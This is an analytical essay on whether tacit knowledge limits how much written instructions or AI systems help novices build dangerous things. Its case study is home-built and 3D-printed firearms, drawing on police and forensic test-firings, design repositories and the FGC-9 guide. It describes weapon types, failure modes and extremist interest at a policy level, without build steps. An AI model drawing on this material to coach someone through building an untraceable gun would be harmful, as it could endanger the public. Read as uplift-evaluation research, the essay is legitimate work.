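# What home-built firearm communities reveal about tacit knowledge barriers to dangerous uplift

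## Tacit knowledge, AI uplift and home-built guns

Home-built guns are firearms that private individuals make for themselves, outside a licensed factory. Some builders work in metal with workshop tools. Since 2013, others have 3D-printed some or most of the parts from digital files. Most people involved are hobbyists and gun-rights advocates who share designs and advice online. Many live in the United States, where making a gun for oneself is usually lawful. Because the designs have been public for years, home gunmaking offers evidence on how much a person gains from having the instructions for something dangerous.

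In early May 2013 Cody Wilson, founder of the American group Defense Distributed, fired a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator and put its files online for free. *Printing Insecurity* (Walther 2014) reports about 100,000 downloads in two days, before the files were taken down at the US State Department's request. Politicians and newspapers warned of hijackings and assassinations. No such attacks occurred in the following decade, and recorded cases of someone firing a printed gun at another person stayed rare for years.

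Nobody knows how many people tried to make a pistol from the file. A download takes one click, so the total of 100,000 probably includes journalists, collectors, the merely curious and people who clicked twice. It also excludes copies that people passed on after the takedown. Still, downloads far outnumber shootings, and one possible explanation is that a file leaves out much of what a builder has to know.

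### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person uses but has not put into words, or could not easily put into words. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has recorded in text, drawings, files or video that others can use. Codification means turning tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge.

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, who remarked that "we can know more than we can tell". His example, which *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* discusses, is a familiar face. Most people can pick one out among a thousand but cannot explain how. Polanyi also considered the police Identikit, a set of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines from which a witness assembles a likeness. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) points out that the kit does convey a face to other people, but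 only because the witness can compare each drawn feature with the face in memory. Codification can therefore work and still depend on uncodified knowledge in the person who uses it.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, thought that the term "tacit knowledge" covered several different things. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he sorts them by why the knowledge stays unspoken.

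Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could have put into words but didn't. They may be keeping it secret or may not realise that the learner needs it. For example, a family recipe might not say to use soft butter because the butter in the writer's kitchen was always soft. A cake made with hard butter then fails, and adding one line to the recipe would fix the problem.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi wrote that a rider who tips by an angle α while moving at speed v should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, but no human rides by calculating this. Collins thinks a robot with fast enough reactions might ride that way, so he counts somatic knowledge as something people can make explicit in principle, even if the explicit version is useless to a beginner.

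Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by spending time with the group's members. The summary of Collins's 2010 book at Chicago Reference mentions the rules of a language and the knowledge a cyclist needs to ride in traffic. The cyclist has to judge what other road users expect, and being able to balance doesn't help with that. Collins sees no way to make this kind of knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future.

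These kinds mostly occur together, and Collins notes that they feel alike to the learner, who in each case has to find somebody who already knows. Scholars disagree about how much tacit knowledge can be written down. Chuma and colleagues contrast the management theorists Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi, who thought that people could convert tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge through metaphors, concepts and models, with Haridimos Tsoukas, who replied that people can display a skill and talk about it but cannot convert it. Collins's answer depends on the kind of tacit knowledge, which seems the most useful approach for gunmaking. A relational gap closes when someone adds the missing line to the guide, and a somatic gap can close when a machine takes over the handwork, roughly as a 3D printer does for part of a gunmaker's job. A collective gap closes only for people who join the group.

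*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* makes a useful objection to Collins, arguing that he confuses what a person knows with how a task works. For example, a robot that can ride a bicycle does not change what a human rider knows. Similarly, readers of a manual do not gain the knowledge or skill to perform a step just because someone has codified it.

### The TEA-laser study

Collins first encountered the problem among physicists. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. It made a good test because anyone could see whether a laboratory's laser worked. In 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built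 or were building one, and he later did interviews at the North American laboratories where the technique had come from.

Nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Four of the twelve transfers he traced involved someone going to work at the source laboratory. Two respondents said they had tried to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both had failed.

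Collins explained one of the causes in a much later interview, Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021). The wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire had too much inductance (resistance to a sudden change in current) for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. People who had only the circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, as seemed natural, and their lasers did not work. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* asks whether this counts as knowledge at all, given that some of the successful builders had copied the short wire without knowing that it mattered. Perhaps it does not, but either way builders could not have learned about the short wire from a paper, because the people who wrote the papers had never noticed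 that it mattered.

Written information could also mislead by being too strict. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

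This study supports only limited conclusions, because the physicists were competing with each other and some were withholding information. Early articles served mainly to establish who had been first, and one scientist described answering visitors' questions truthfully without volunteering the rest. Collins later judged that much of the knowledge the builders lacked was relational. In a footnote to the 1974 paper, he also mentions a newer article with scale drawings and part numbers, which an American university laboratory was trying to follow. The laboratory began by telephoning the people who wrote it, and Collins did not yet know how the attempt would end. Modern gunmaking guides are much more like that article than the early ones, because their writers want strangers to succeed.

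Other differences point the opposite way. The laser builders were professional physicists, while many people who download gun files are novices, with no training or practice in the task. Collins also did not rule out that some laboratory could succeed from publications alone, and he said he had picked a field unusually well suited to showing the effect. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a second case. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which describes how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy, and Collins attributed the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge.

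### Uplift, and why developers and governments measure it

A manual gives every reader the same text, but a person can ask an AI system a question, describe what went wrong and ask again. Researchers run uplift studies to find out whether this helps a novice do something dangerous. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it. Nobody can observe the same person doing a task for the first time both with and without AI, so researchers usually assign people at random to either AI access or the internet alone and compare the groups.

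Organizations use "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access as uplift, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt, and OpenAI has used the word for changes from one version of a model to the next. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, add that "uplift study" is a misnomer, because some such studies find no improvement.

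*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring uplift as a ratio, U = HAI/H, where HAI is people's performance with AI and H is their performance without it. A value of 1 means no uplift. The ratio is easy to read but doesn't show the starting success rate. U is 5 whether success rises from 1% to 5% or from 10% to 50%. If nobody succeeds without AI, H is zero and U becomes infinite, whether one person in the AI group succeeded or ninety did. Unaided novices may well all fail at a hard physical task, so studies of such tasks also need to report the difference between the two success rates. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also recommends taking several measurements at key points along a procedure and recording how people used the AI system.

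AI developers measure uplift because their own safety rules depend on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for stronger protections once a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A separate threshold covers models that could replace the few specialists whose expertise Anthropic considers the main barrier to novel weapons today. OpenAI's "High" threshold, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, covers models that, compared with the tools available in 2021, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Such rules are based on how much help the model adds, so a model that recites textbook facts does not cross the threshold if the textbook would have helped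 as much.

Governments address uplift through broader evaluation requirements. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models and that laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. These laws don't require uplift studies, but most other evaluations compare AI systems with one another, while an uplift study measures how AI affects the people who use it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a similar reason in *Latest from the FMF* for co-funding a large laboratory trial with non-experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports early results suggesting that AI helps people more with analysis on a computer than with work at the laboratory bench, which is roughly what Collins's work on tacit knowledge would lead one to expect.

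### Printed guns and the older metal ones

Analysts sort printed guns by how much of the weapon comes off the printer.

A fully printed gun is made almost entirely of 3D-printed plastic. The best-known example is the Liberator, and results in official test firings ranged from a lethal shot to the pistol exploding. A hybrid gun, such as the FGC-9, strengthens printed parts with unregulated metal ones. Hybrids appeal to builders in countries with strict gun laws because none of the parts requires a licence to buy. A parts-kit gun combines factory-made gun parts with a printed frame or receiver, the piece that holds the others together. Parts-kit guns are the most reliable of the three types. They are popular in the United States, where the other parts are easy to buy because the law generally treats only the frame or receiver as the firearm.

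The categories overlap slightly, and experts sometimes disagree about where a design belongs, but the distinction matters because each category requires very different work from the maker. Someone who finishes a parts-kit gun has printed one component and bought the mechanically demanding ones. A hybrid also requires making or adapting metal parts. A police force that reports a rise in "3D-printed guns" may be counting both, in which case its figure is a poor measure of how much skill has spread.

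People made guns at home long before 3D printing. Resistance workshops in occupied Europe copied the British Sten submachine gun during the Second World War. In 1998 Philip Luty, a British designer who thought everyone should be able to own a gun, published a manual for making one from metal at home, and others have imitated his designs ever since. Explicit knowledge of how to build a gun at home was therefore available fifteen years before the Liberator. Printing changed the handwork and let a design file and a machine replace some of the maker's skill.

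### The steps from a file to a usable weapon

Between a download and a shooting lie several steps, and people can drop out at any of them.

| Step | What it takes to get past it | What may stop a person |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain files | A design and, usually, a guide | Very little, though some countries prosecute possession |
| Get equipment and parts | A printer or tools, and whatever else the design needs | Cost, law, fear of attention, fading interest |
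| Make | Finished parts of adequate quality | Inexperience, or something the guide leaves out |
| Assemble | Parts that fit and move together | Poor judgement of fit, which comes with practice |
| Fire once | A working gun | Hidden faults, or fear of injury |
| Fire reliably | A reliable gun | Failure to find the cause of a fault |
| Use | A gun in a crime, an attack or a war | No wish to hurt anyone, arrest, a better weapon to hand |

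Here, a working gun is one that fires at least once, and a reliable gun is one that fires repeatedly without failing or injuring the user. The stages don't always follow the order a table suggests. An attacker can set out with a gun that has fired only once, or never. When a gun jams, the builder returns to the making stage to troubleshoot, which means finding out why the attempt failed and correcting it.

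Steps that each look like a minor obstacle can together stop almost everyone. If, for illustration, half of the people gave up or failed at each of the six steps after the download, fewer than 1,600 out of 100,000 would reach the end. The same result could come from one step that stops more than 98 people in 100 and five that stop nobody. These cases can't be distinguished using only the numbers of downloads and shootings.

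### Lack of skill or lack of need

Those counts also cannot show why people dropped out. One explanation is that people try to make the gun but fail because they lack the tacit knowledge. The other is that most people who download the files never seriously try, because they do not want a weapon or can get a better one more easily.

Within two years of the Liberator's release, Walther argued that criminals had little need for printed guns. He cites a 2007 estimate that civilians owned some 650 million guns, of which only about 79 million were registered. A criminal could probably get an unregistered metal gun more easily than a Liberator, and it would work better. He guessed that printed guns would appeal mostly to people who already had access to ordinary ones and liked the novelty. The argument is good for the Liberator in 2014, when home printers were expensive. It is weaker for the better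 designs and cheaper printers that followed, and weaker still for countries where illegal guns are scarce. Walther also acknowledged that someone can print a gun in complete secrecy, while an illegal buyer has to deal with another person. For a lone attacker who fears informers, secrecy could matter more than the gun's quality.

The two explanations imply different patterns. If lack of skill is the obstacle, there should be many attempts, with many failures in making, assembling and firing the guns, and beginners should do better when experienced builders help them. If lack of need is the obstacle, there should be few attempts, most determined attempts should succeed, and attempts should be more common where ordinary guns are hard to get.

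In practice the two are hard to separate, because motive determines how long a person keeps trying. Someone who already owns a factory-made pistol may quit after one bad print, while someone with no other way to get a gun may keep trying for months. The first bad print looks the same in both cases. When police arrest a builder partway through, the attempt is a censored case, meaning that its eventual outcome is unknown. Counting it as a failure would make gunmaking look harder than it is.

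This distinction matters for AI because a system that answers a novice's questions might remove part of a skill barrier. It would do much less to increase the number of people who build guns if most of those 100,000 downloads came from people who never meant to build anything.

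## Test-firing studies of printed guns

Since May 2013, police forces and forensic laboratories in several countries have downloaded gun designs, printed the guns and fired them. The testers had technical training, decent equipment and a reason to finish. When their guns failed, the likely cause was therefore the design, the equipment or a choice that the instructions left to the builder, rather than inexperience or a lack of interest.

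### Police tests of the Liberator

The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) tested the Liberator between May and July 2013, mostly at its Fire Research Laboratory in Maryland, according to a letter from ATF (2013) to Senator Edward Markey. Federal specialists made the guns, but sources differ on which agency they worked for. HuffPost quotes the chief of ATF's firearms technology branch as saying "we created firearms from those files". *Audit of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ Monitoring* (2021), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, credits the airport security agency TSA with the printing.

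The agents tried two plastics. Computerworld reported that guns printed in one exploded on the first shot, while a gun printed in the other fired eight times without incident. The agents then stopped testing that gun, so it might have burst on the ninth shot or lasted much longer. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's summary is less favourable, saying that a Liberator could fire one shot or a few before it broke apart.

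The Austrian Interior Ministry tested a Liberator in May 2013. Its experts printed the gun in 30 hours on a consumer printer and fired four shots into gelatin, according to The New York Times' *Authorities Worry 3-D Printers May Undermine Europe’s Gun Laws* (2013). A ministry spokesman told the newspaper that the test clearly showed a working gun was possible. Walther adds that the experts had to change the barrel after each shot, so the gun worked but was hardly reliable.

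Police in New South Wales, Australia, printed two pistols. The Register's *'Catastrophic failure' of 3D-printed gun in Oz Police test* (2013) reported that one bullet went 17 centimetres into a block meant to simulate flesh. The police also had a misfire that could have seriously injured anyone holding the gun. Popular Science (2013) notes that they used a cheaper printer and a weaker plastic than Defense Distributed had, and plans from an anonymous engineer in Wisconsin. Because the printer, plastic and plans all differed, nobody can say which caused the misfire.

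Germany's federal criminal police had the worst results. In 2014 the Austrian Interior Ministry's magazine reported that the Germans usually needed many attempts to set up the printer, and that their guns fired in only a few cases. The first shot left those guns too damaged to fire again, and some burst so badly that the shooter was in more danger than the target. The magazine concluded that there were far more practical ways to get a gun illegally.

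Cody Wilson, the Liberator's designer, thought the police had rigged the tests. He argued in Computerworld that some parts of the pistol do not work in the weak plastics that make it explode, so the testers must have combined materials to get a spectacular failure. Wilson was defending his own design, and his claim about the testers' motives is hard to check. His technical claim is more plausible, because parts of some guns in later tests broke before the guns could fire.

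### The laboratory experiments

The most detailed results come from forensic scientists at the University of Lausanne, who wanted to know what traces a printed gun leaves at a crime scene. To collect the traces, they had to get the guns to fire. In each experiment, they clamped the gun in a rest, put protective glass behind it and pulled the trigger with a string.

In *How to recognize the traces left on a crime scene*, Honsberger, Rhumorbarbe and colleagues printed nine Liberators on a high-end industrial machine. They completed only six because springs tended to break during assembly. All six fired. Four barrels broke while the bullet was still inside, and the other two stayed intact. The bullets were 40 to 60% slower than those from a factory-made pistol of the same calibre, and five of the six tumbled in flight. One bullet still went 21 centimetres into ballistic soap, a flesh substitute.

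Trincat, Saner and colleagues (2021), in *Influence of the printing process on the traces produced by the discharge*, used the same files to make 36 more Liberators on four printers. Eighteen came from a printer that hardens liquid resin with light, and none of those fired. Nine could not be completed because parts were missing, did not fit together or snapped under strain. The researchers assembled the other nine, but pieces broke when they cocked the gun or the springs went soft.

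All 18 guns from the other three printers fired, although some needed several attempts and replacement parts, and every barrel broke. Guns from one printer fired on the first or second attempt but burst into more pieces than the others, so ease of firing did not indicate safety. Only seven of the 18 bullets hit a target three metres away.

In *Was a 3D-printed firearm discharged?*, Szwed, Schaufelbühl and colleagues (2023) made one each of six fully printed models other than the Liberator, three single-shot pistols and three revolvers, all reputed to work. The printing was straightforward, but none of the guns fired on the first try. They took about five to ten tries on average, and one model took about 20. Some instructions were vague or missing, so the team had to find out by trial and error how to shape one small handmade part and which bought parts to use. They also had to alter the files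 for three of the models. Each gun eventually fired one shot, but two exploded and none could fire again without new parts.

The Colorado Bureau of Investigation did similar work in the United States. *Comprehensive Forensic Analysis of 3D-Printed Firearms* (Brezen, Champlin and colleagues, 2017) describes how forensic scientists worked with engineers to select, print and fire plastic guns. They recorded how well the guns fired, but the abstract gives no counts. Honsberger and colleagues cite a related presentation by Carol Crowe, a member of the Colorado team, on plastic particles in the residue from a Liberator, so at least one Liberator evidently fired.

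| Test | Who made the guns | Guns made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATF, United States, 2013 | Federal specialists | Several, in two plastics | One plastic exploded on the first shot; a gun in the other fired eight times |
| Interior Ministry, Austria, 2013 | Ministry experts | 1 | Four shots, with a new barrel each time |
| New South Wales Police, 2013 | Police ballistics team | 2 | At least one successful shot and one dangerous misfire |
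| Federal criminal police, Germany, by 2014 | Police specialists | Not stated | Only a few fired even once |
| Colorado Bureau of Investigation, by 2017 | Forensic scientists and engineers | Not stated | At least one fired; no success rate stated |
| Lausanne and Bern, 2018 | Forensic scientists | 9 | 6 assembled; all 6 fired; 4 barrels broke |
| Lausanne, 2021, resin printer | Forensic scientists | 18 | 9 assembled; none fired |
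| Lausanne, 2021, three other printers | Forensic scientists | 18 | All fired; every barrel broke |
| Lausanne, 2023, six other models | Forensic scientists | 6 | All fired once after repeated tries; none usable afterwards |

### Failure of a design and failure of a builder

A printed gun may break or not work because the builder lacked the skill to build a sound design, or because the design fails even when a competent person follows the instructions with suitable equipment. A burst barrel can look the same in both cases, so a broken gun that police seize from a beginner isn't enough to tell whether the design or the builder was at fault.

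The Lausanne barrels seem to have failed mostly because of their design, or their design and material together. Across the three experiments, trained people fired 30 pistols made on five printers, and the barrel or cylinder broke on 28 of them. A novice with the same files and plastic could hardly have done better, and more skill at assembly would not have kept the barrels intact.

The misfires are harder to classify, because Szwed and colleagues blame the instructions for some of them but also conclude that success depends on the maker's craft skills. Their team knew forensic science and 3D printing but not necessarily these particular guns, so an experienced hobbyist might have needed fewer tries. Online videos of some of these designs show few failures, and one model reportedly fired fourteen shots before it was damaged. The researchers suggest that the hobbyists may have used different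 equipment or ammunition. People are also more likely to post a video of a gun that works. A skilled builder may therefore get better results than the laboratory did.

The Lausanne team apparently got from published files to working guns without help from anyone who had already built one, which none of the laser builders in Collins's study had managed. One reason may be that a misfire is a minor setback and shows at once that something is wrong, so a patient builder can change one thing and try again. Anyone who gave up after the first misfire would have ended up with no working gun from any of the six designs.

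ATF officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that printing a gun takes more technical knowledge than the average person has. They may be right, but specialists made the guns ATF tested, so the test firings are not evidence for that claim.

### The choices a file leaves open

The usual kind of design file records only the outer surface of each part. The builder chooses the plastic, the printer and the print settings, and a bad choice may not show until the gun fires.

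ATF's tests of two plastics are the clearest example, because the pistol design was the same for both. Anyone who knew how differently the plastics behaved could have told a beginner in a sentence, so Collins would class this as relational tacit knowledge. For two of the six models in the 2023 study, the designers had warned builders in writing not to use the plastic that Szwed and colleagues then used. The researchers deliberately ignored the warning to keep conditions the same for every model, and because hobbyists use that plastic most. Some of the damage they recorded therefore came from disregarding explicit knowledge.

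Naming the type of plastic would not have fully explained why some barrels survived and others broke. Trincat and colleagues made some of their Liberators in the same general type of plastic as ATF's eight-shot gun, and all of those barrels broke. They had also used the same files and ammunition as the 2018 experiment, in which two barrels stayed intact. They suggest several possible reasons, including the quality of the printer, the exact plastic, and parts that came out a slightly different size from the drawing. The differences in size were unintended, and a builder who gets such a detail right by luck cannot pass it on, as with the laser builders' short wire.

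According to Szwed and colleagues, getting the small handmade part to fit depends on the maker's skill and experience. A drawing with measurements would probably have saved the team several tries, so some of the gap was relational. The rest was somatic, because it depended on the maker's practised physical skill.

The same team also created a new piece of relational knowledge. They worked out the changes that made the guns function, but deliberately left the details out of their article. Readers now know that the published files need changes, but not which ones.

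### Limits of the tests

The samples are small. Szwed and colleagues made one gun of each model and fired it once. All six worked, but that would happen about one time in eight even if each gun had only a 70% chance of working. The team also kept trying until every gun had fired. Their result shows that these designs can work, but not how often.

All six models worked if a single shot counts as success, and the paper calls them functional. None could fire a second shot without new parts, even though three were revolvers, which are designed to fire more than once. Whether one shot is enough depends on the user. Walther reports the police argument that an assassin might need only one round, but someone who wants a gun for self-defence or for fighting in a war needs a reliable one.

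The clamp and string also removed an obstacle that a person at home would face. A builder who has read about exploding pistols has to decide whether to hold one and pull the trigger, and many might sensibly stop there. None of these teams gave the files to novices, so the tests cover only specialists. Comparing the two groups on the same design and equipment would show how much of the failure comes from lack of skill.

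The guns tested are also out of date. *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web* (Schaufelbühl, Szwed and colleagues, 2023) collected more than 2,100 designs and found that hybrid and parts-kit guns had gained popularity because they were more reliable than fully printed ones. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) found that police now typically come across those types or single printed components. Official testing was slow to follow. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, ATF had examined some seized guns by late 2021 but had not set out to test hybrids, and a printer it bought in 2020 to make test guns was still unused the following May. Szwed and colleagues recommended that later studies include hybrid and parts-kit designs.

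The burst plastic barrels are a poor guide to how hybrid guns, which have metal parts, would perform. Design flaws may cause fewer failures in hybrids, and builders' mistakes may cause more, which would make skill more important than it was for the Liberator.

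## Published instructions and designs that demand less skill

The forensic scientists in Lausanne had to work out by trial and error what some of their instructions left out. A novice might not manage that, so good instructions probably matter more to beginners than to specialists. Since 2013 hobbyists have written much fuller guides and redesigned the guns. Printers have also become cheaper and easier to use, so a beginner today faces a different task from the people who first downloaded the Liberator.

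### Accurate instructions for crude guns

Some right-wing extremist documents contain detailed instructions for making guns. *From Liberators to Lutys* (2025), a study from two Australian universities, assessed the accuracy of these instructions and considered them alongside recent Australian court cases involving homemade guns and extreme right-wing views. It found the instructions mostly accurate, "albeit with crude and limited production". That phrase could describe the guns the documents teach people to make or the guns extremists have made.

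"Mostly accurate" describes the text and doesn't measure how often readers succeed. A companion study from the same universities, *Always out-gun your enemy* (2025), examined extremists' advice on factory-made guns. It combined literature reviews and an Australian case study with a "weapons intelligence assessment" of the instructions in eleven manifestos, and found that the instructions varied in accuracy. The two studies covered different kinds of advice and may have used different standards, so the difference in their findings doesn't necessarily mean that extremists understand homemade guns better than factory-made ones.

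Accurate instructions can still lead to a bad gun if the design is poor, as it was for the Liberators that broke in Lausanne.

Instructions can also be accurate but incomplete, like the cake recipe that doesn't say the butter should be soft. Expert reviewers are good at finding false statements but may overlook gaps they fill from their own experience. Finally, a reader may understand a correct and complete instruction and still lack the practice to carry it out.

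*From Liberators to Lutys* adds that production depends on which materials people can get and which guns are popular locally, and neither has much to do with the accuracy of the instructions. Similarly, a high grade from experts shows that an AI system's written answers are correct, but a novice might still be unable to use them.

### The designs on the open web

The extremist documents are a small part of what is available. Between early 2021 and April 2023, Schaufelbühl and colleagues searched the open web for printed-gun designs and recorded 2,133 entries from seven websites. They noted each entry's model, gun type, ammunition, date and, where possible, designer or publisher.

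They sorted the entries into fully printed, hybrid and parts-kit guns. The line between the first two can be unclear, so they counted a gun as fully printed only if all its essential parts, including the barrel, were printed.

| Type | Entries | Distinct designs |
|---|---|---|
| Fully printed | 270 | About 85 |
| Hybrid | About 320 | About 170 |
| Parts-kit | 1,544 | More than 750 |

The number of distinct designs is closer to 1,000 than to 2,100, because many entries were copies of the same files on different sites and many others were remixes, which mostly change how a gun looks. One pistol frame accounted for 147 entries, and the Liberator and its variants for more than 70.

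Postings of fully printed designs surged a last time in 2020 and then fell sharply. Hybrid designs rose steadily, and parts-kit designs rose fastest, largely because of remixes. These trends are based on the dates people posted files to each site, which may be long after a design's first release.

The researchers found instructions for nearly 1,100 entries, or about half. The true share is probably higher, because almost 40% of the entries came from two sites where the team had limited access to the files. If none of the instructions they found came from those two sites, more than four in five of the remaining entries had some. Nearly three quarters of the instructions were plain text files of a few pages at most. The rest were more elaborate documents, mainly for designs published since 2019, and some ran to dozens of pages. Only about one entry in eight came with one of these detailed manuals,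 the kind that worries police.

Experts disagree about how much skill parts-kit guns take. Schaufelbühl and colleagues write that the skill required rises from fully printed guns to hybrids and again to parts-kit guns. Hays, Ivan T. and Jenzen-Jones (2023), in *Desktop Firearms*, also rate fully printed guns the easiest to produce, but they rate hybrids and parts-kit guns as equally difficult. Neither ranking is based on watching beginners. Ivan T. also develops designs for Deterrence Dispensed, an online network of printed-gun designers, so he may underestimate what a beginner would find hard. Both rankings probably overstate how hard parts-kit guns are compared with hybrids, because a factory has already made the most demanding parts, even if the parts-kit gun is mechanically the most complicated of the three.

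### How the FGC-9 came about

The FGC-9, a hybrid whose initials stand for "Fuck Gun Control", has by far the best-known guide. *Behind the Mask* (Basra, 2023) identifies the gun's designer as Jacob Duygu, a German who called himself JStark1809 online. Duygu wanted a gun at home without asking the state for permission. He thought buying one illegally was "basically impossible" for someone without serious criminal connections, and he gave up on smuggling in regulated parts because he feared prison. His case fits the prediction that people will try harder to make guns where ordinary ones are scarce.

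In 2018 Duygu downloaded rifle files that Defense Distributed had published. He had only just learned to use design software, but he could see that the set was incomplete and some parts were badly wrong. He told Cody Wilson that the files were "useless", and Wilson replied that he should fix them himself. A builder with all the necessary skill could still have failed with those files because the explicit knowledge in them was faulty. Studies that attribute every failed build to missing tacit knowledge would misclassify such cases.

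Duygu drew on other hobbyists' work. He founded Deterrence Dispensed, whose online community had almost 1,000 users by August 2019, although many probably never designed anything. He adapted an earlier printed gun by a designer known as Derwood, and members still argue about how much credit Derwood deserves. Another hobbyist had publicised a way to finish the barrel at home, and Ivan T. incorporated it into the design. The FGC-9 took more than a year to develop and came out in March 2020. An improved version followed in April 2021, with contributions from two other members.

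The main change was legal, since the FGC-9 used no part that European countries regulated. Derwood's gun had used some factory-made gun parts, which are easy to buy in much of the United States but regulated in Europe. Builders of the FGC-9 instead had to make metal parts that an American could order. Hays and colleagues call a gun made without any gun parts one of the hardest problems a designer can take on. Its instructions must explain how to make the remaining parts, while those for other designs need to cover only printing, assembly and troubleshooting.

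This helps to explain why the guide is so long. According to Schaufelbühl and colleagues, the manual for the improved version has 194 pages and covers each step in detail. Basra describes the original guide as meticulous, unlike those for earlier printed guns, and says novices worldwide can understand it. The Conversation's *Gun control is dead and we killed it* (2024) compares the guide to an Ikea assembly booklet and reports Duygu's estimate that a novice would need eight days to make the gun from scratch.

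The estimate is Duygu's opinion of his own design, not the result of a trial with beginners, and he wanted people to believe that gun control was finished. There is better evidence that the design works. People in several countries have made the gun, including rebels in Myanmar, and ballistics specialists in the Australian Federal Police built one for a television programme. Michael Taylor, the force's forensics coordinator, said it performed comparably to other firearms "if it's manufactured effectively" (RNZ, 2024). That condition matters because a beginner may still make a good design badly.

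### Three ways to reduce the need for skill

Duygu and his collaborators wrote down what builders needed to know, redesigned the gun to avoid some difficulties, and used a cheap machine for much of the precise work.

Writing know-how down helps people who could do a step if somebody explained it. It is the only one of the three that counts as codification, and it works best on the gaps that Collins calls relational. Its drawback is length, since a reader can misunderstand, skip or tire of a 194-page manual. Hays and colleagues warn that builders who don't follow the specifications can end up with weaker guns that are more dangerous to fire. They also note that the documents for many fully printed guns are sparse or leave much to the builder's interpretation.

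Redesign can remove a hard step, so that builders get a better gun without having to learn more. Parts-kit guns are the clearest case, because the factory did the skilled work of making the parts. Major design groups also encourage simple designs. Hays and colleagues report that before volunteers test a gun, it generally has to be something an average person could make without extensive machining or expensive tools. But removing one difficulty may introduce another, as when the FGC-9 avoided regulated parts but left builders with more metalwork.

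A machine can make up for a beginner's lack of manual precision. Once a 3D printer is working properly, it makes a complicated shape as accurately for a novice as for an expert. Hays and colleagues consider a printer much easier to learn than a manual milling machine, which cuts metal under the operator's control. A printer can also make jigs, guides that hold a part in place or show where to cut, so some of its precision carries over into work done by hand.

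The builder still has to get the printer working. In 2014, German police specialists usually needed many attempts to set theirs up. Some consumer printers now do part of the set-up automatically, so this obstacle has probably shrunk even without better gun-building instructions.

All three things changed between the Liberator and the FGC-9, and the online community also grew, so the FGC-9's spread can't show how much the guide contributed. Researchers could test this fairly by giving two groups of beginners the same printer, parts and design for a harmless mechanism of similar difficulty, and giving only one group the full guide. The result would be useful for thinking about AI, because a chatbot that answers a beginner's questions helps in much the same way as a longer guide, but doesn't provide a better printer or a factory-made barrel.

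### Whether printing removed the skill barrier

Hays and colleagues write that producing fairly complex gun parts takes less skill and experience than ever before, though it is still not quite as simple as pressing "print". In their view, people are held back mainly by a lack of interest and determination. Enthusiasts often go further and claim that almost anyone can now make a gun.

Basra (2022), in *The Future is Now*, examined nine cases since 2019 in which extremists or paramilitaries in Europe and Australia had made printed guns, tried to make them or obtained the designs. He argued that printing was "not a shortcut" because it still took considerable time and effort. A would-be attacker also has to obtain ammunition and avoid police attention throughout, and each step from file to tested gun can frustrate or discourage someone who isn't fully committed.

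This is a good argument against the idea that a printer delivers a finished weapon, but a task can take a lot of time and effort without requiring much skill. Assembling a large flat-pack wardrobe, for example, can take all day. If Duygu's estimate of eight days is even roughly right, making an FGC-9 could be slow and tedious for a novice without being especially difficult, and someone who gives up on the fifth day may have run out of patience rather than ability.

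Basra's nine cases don't show how many people give up, or why. Most became public because police made an arrest, so they leave out anyone who quietly abandoned the idea and anyone who finished a gun without being caught. Basra acknowledges that nobody knows how many extremists considered printing and dropped it. His one example is the man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022. The man wrote in his diary about printing a component to convert a gun to automatic fire, but didn't go ahead. Basra points out that the guns he could buy legally were enough for his purposes, so his decision is more likely to reflect a lack of need than a lack of skill.

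Basra also wrote that the technical knowledge required was decreasing. This is compatible with his main argument because printing had lowered the skill barrier by 2022 but had not removed it, and other weapons were still less trouble for most attackers.

### An afternoon with an expert

A more recent example seems to support the enthusiasts. *3D-Printed Guns Are Getting Good*, published in March 2026 by the American libertarian magazine Reason, describes how its author built two parts-kit guns in an afternoon, then fired them in a Florida backyard. The pistol took a little more than half an hour to assemble, and the rifle was more complicated. The article's subtitle concludes that if its author can build a working handgun in under two hours, "so can you".

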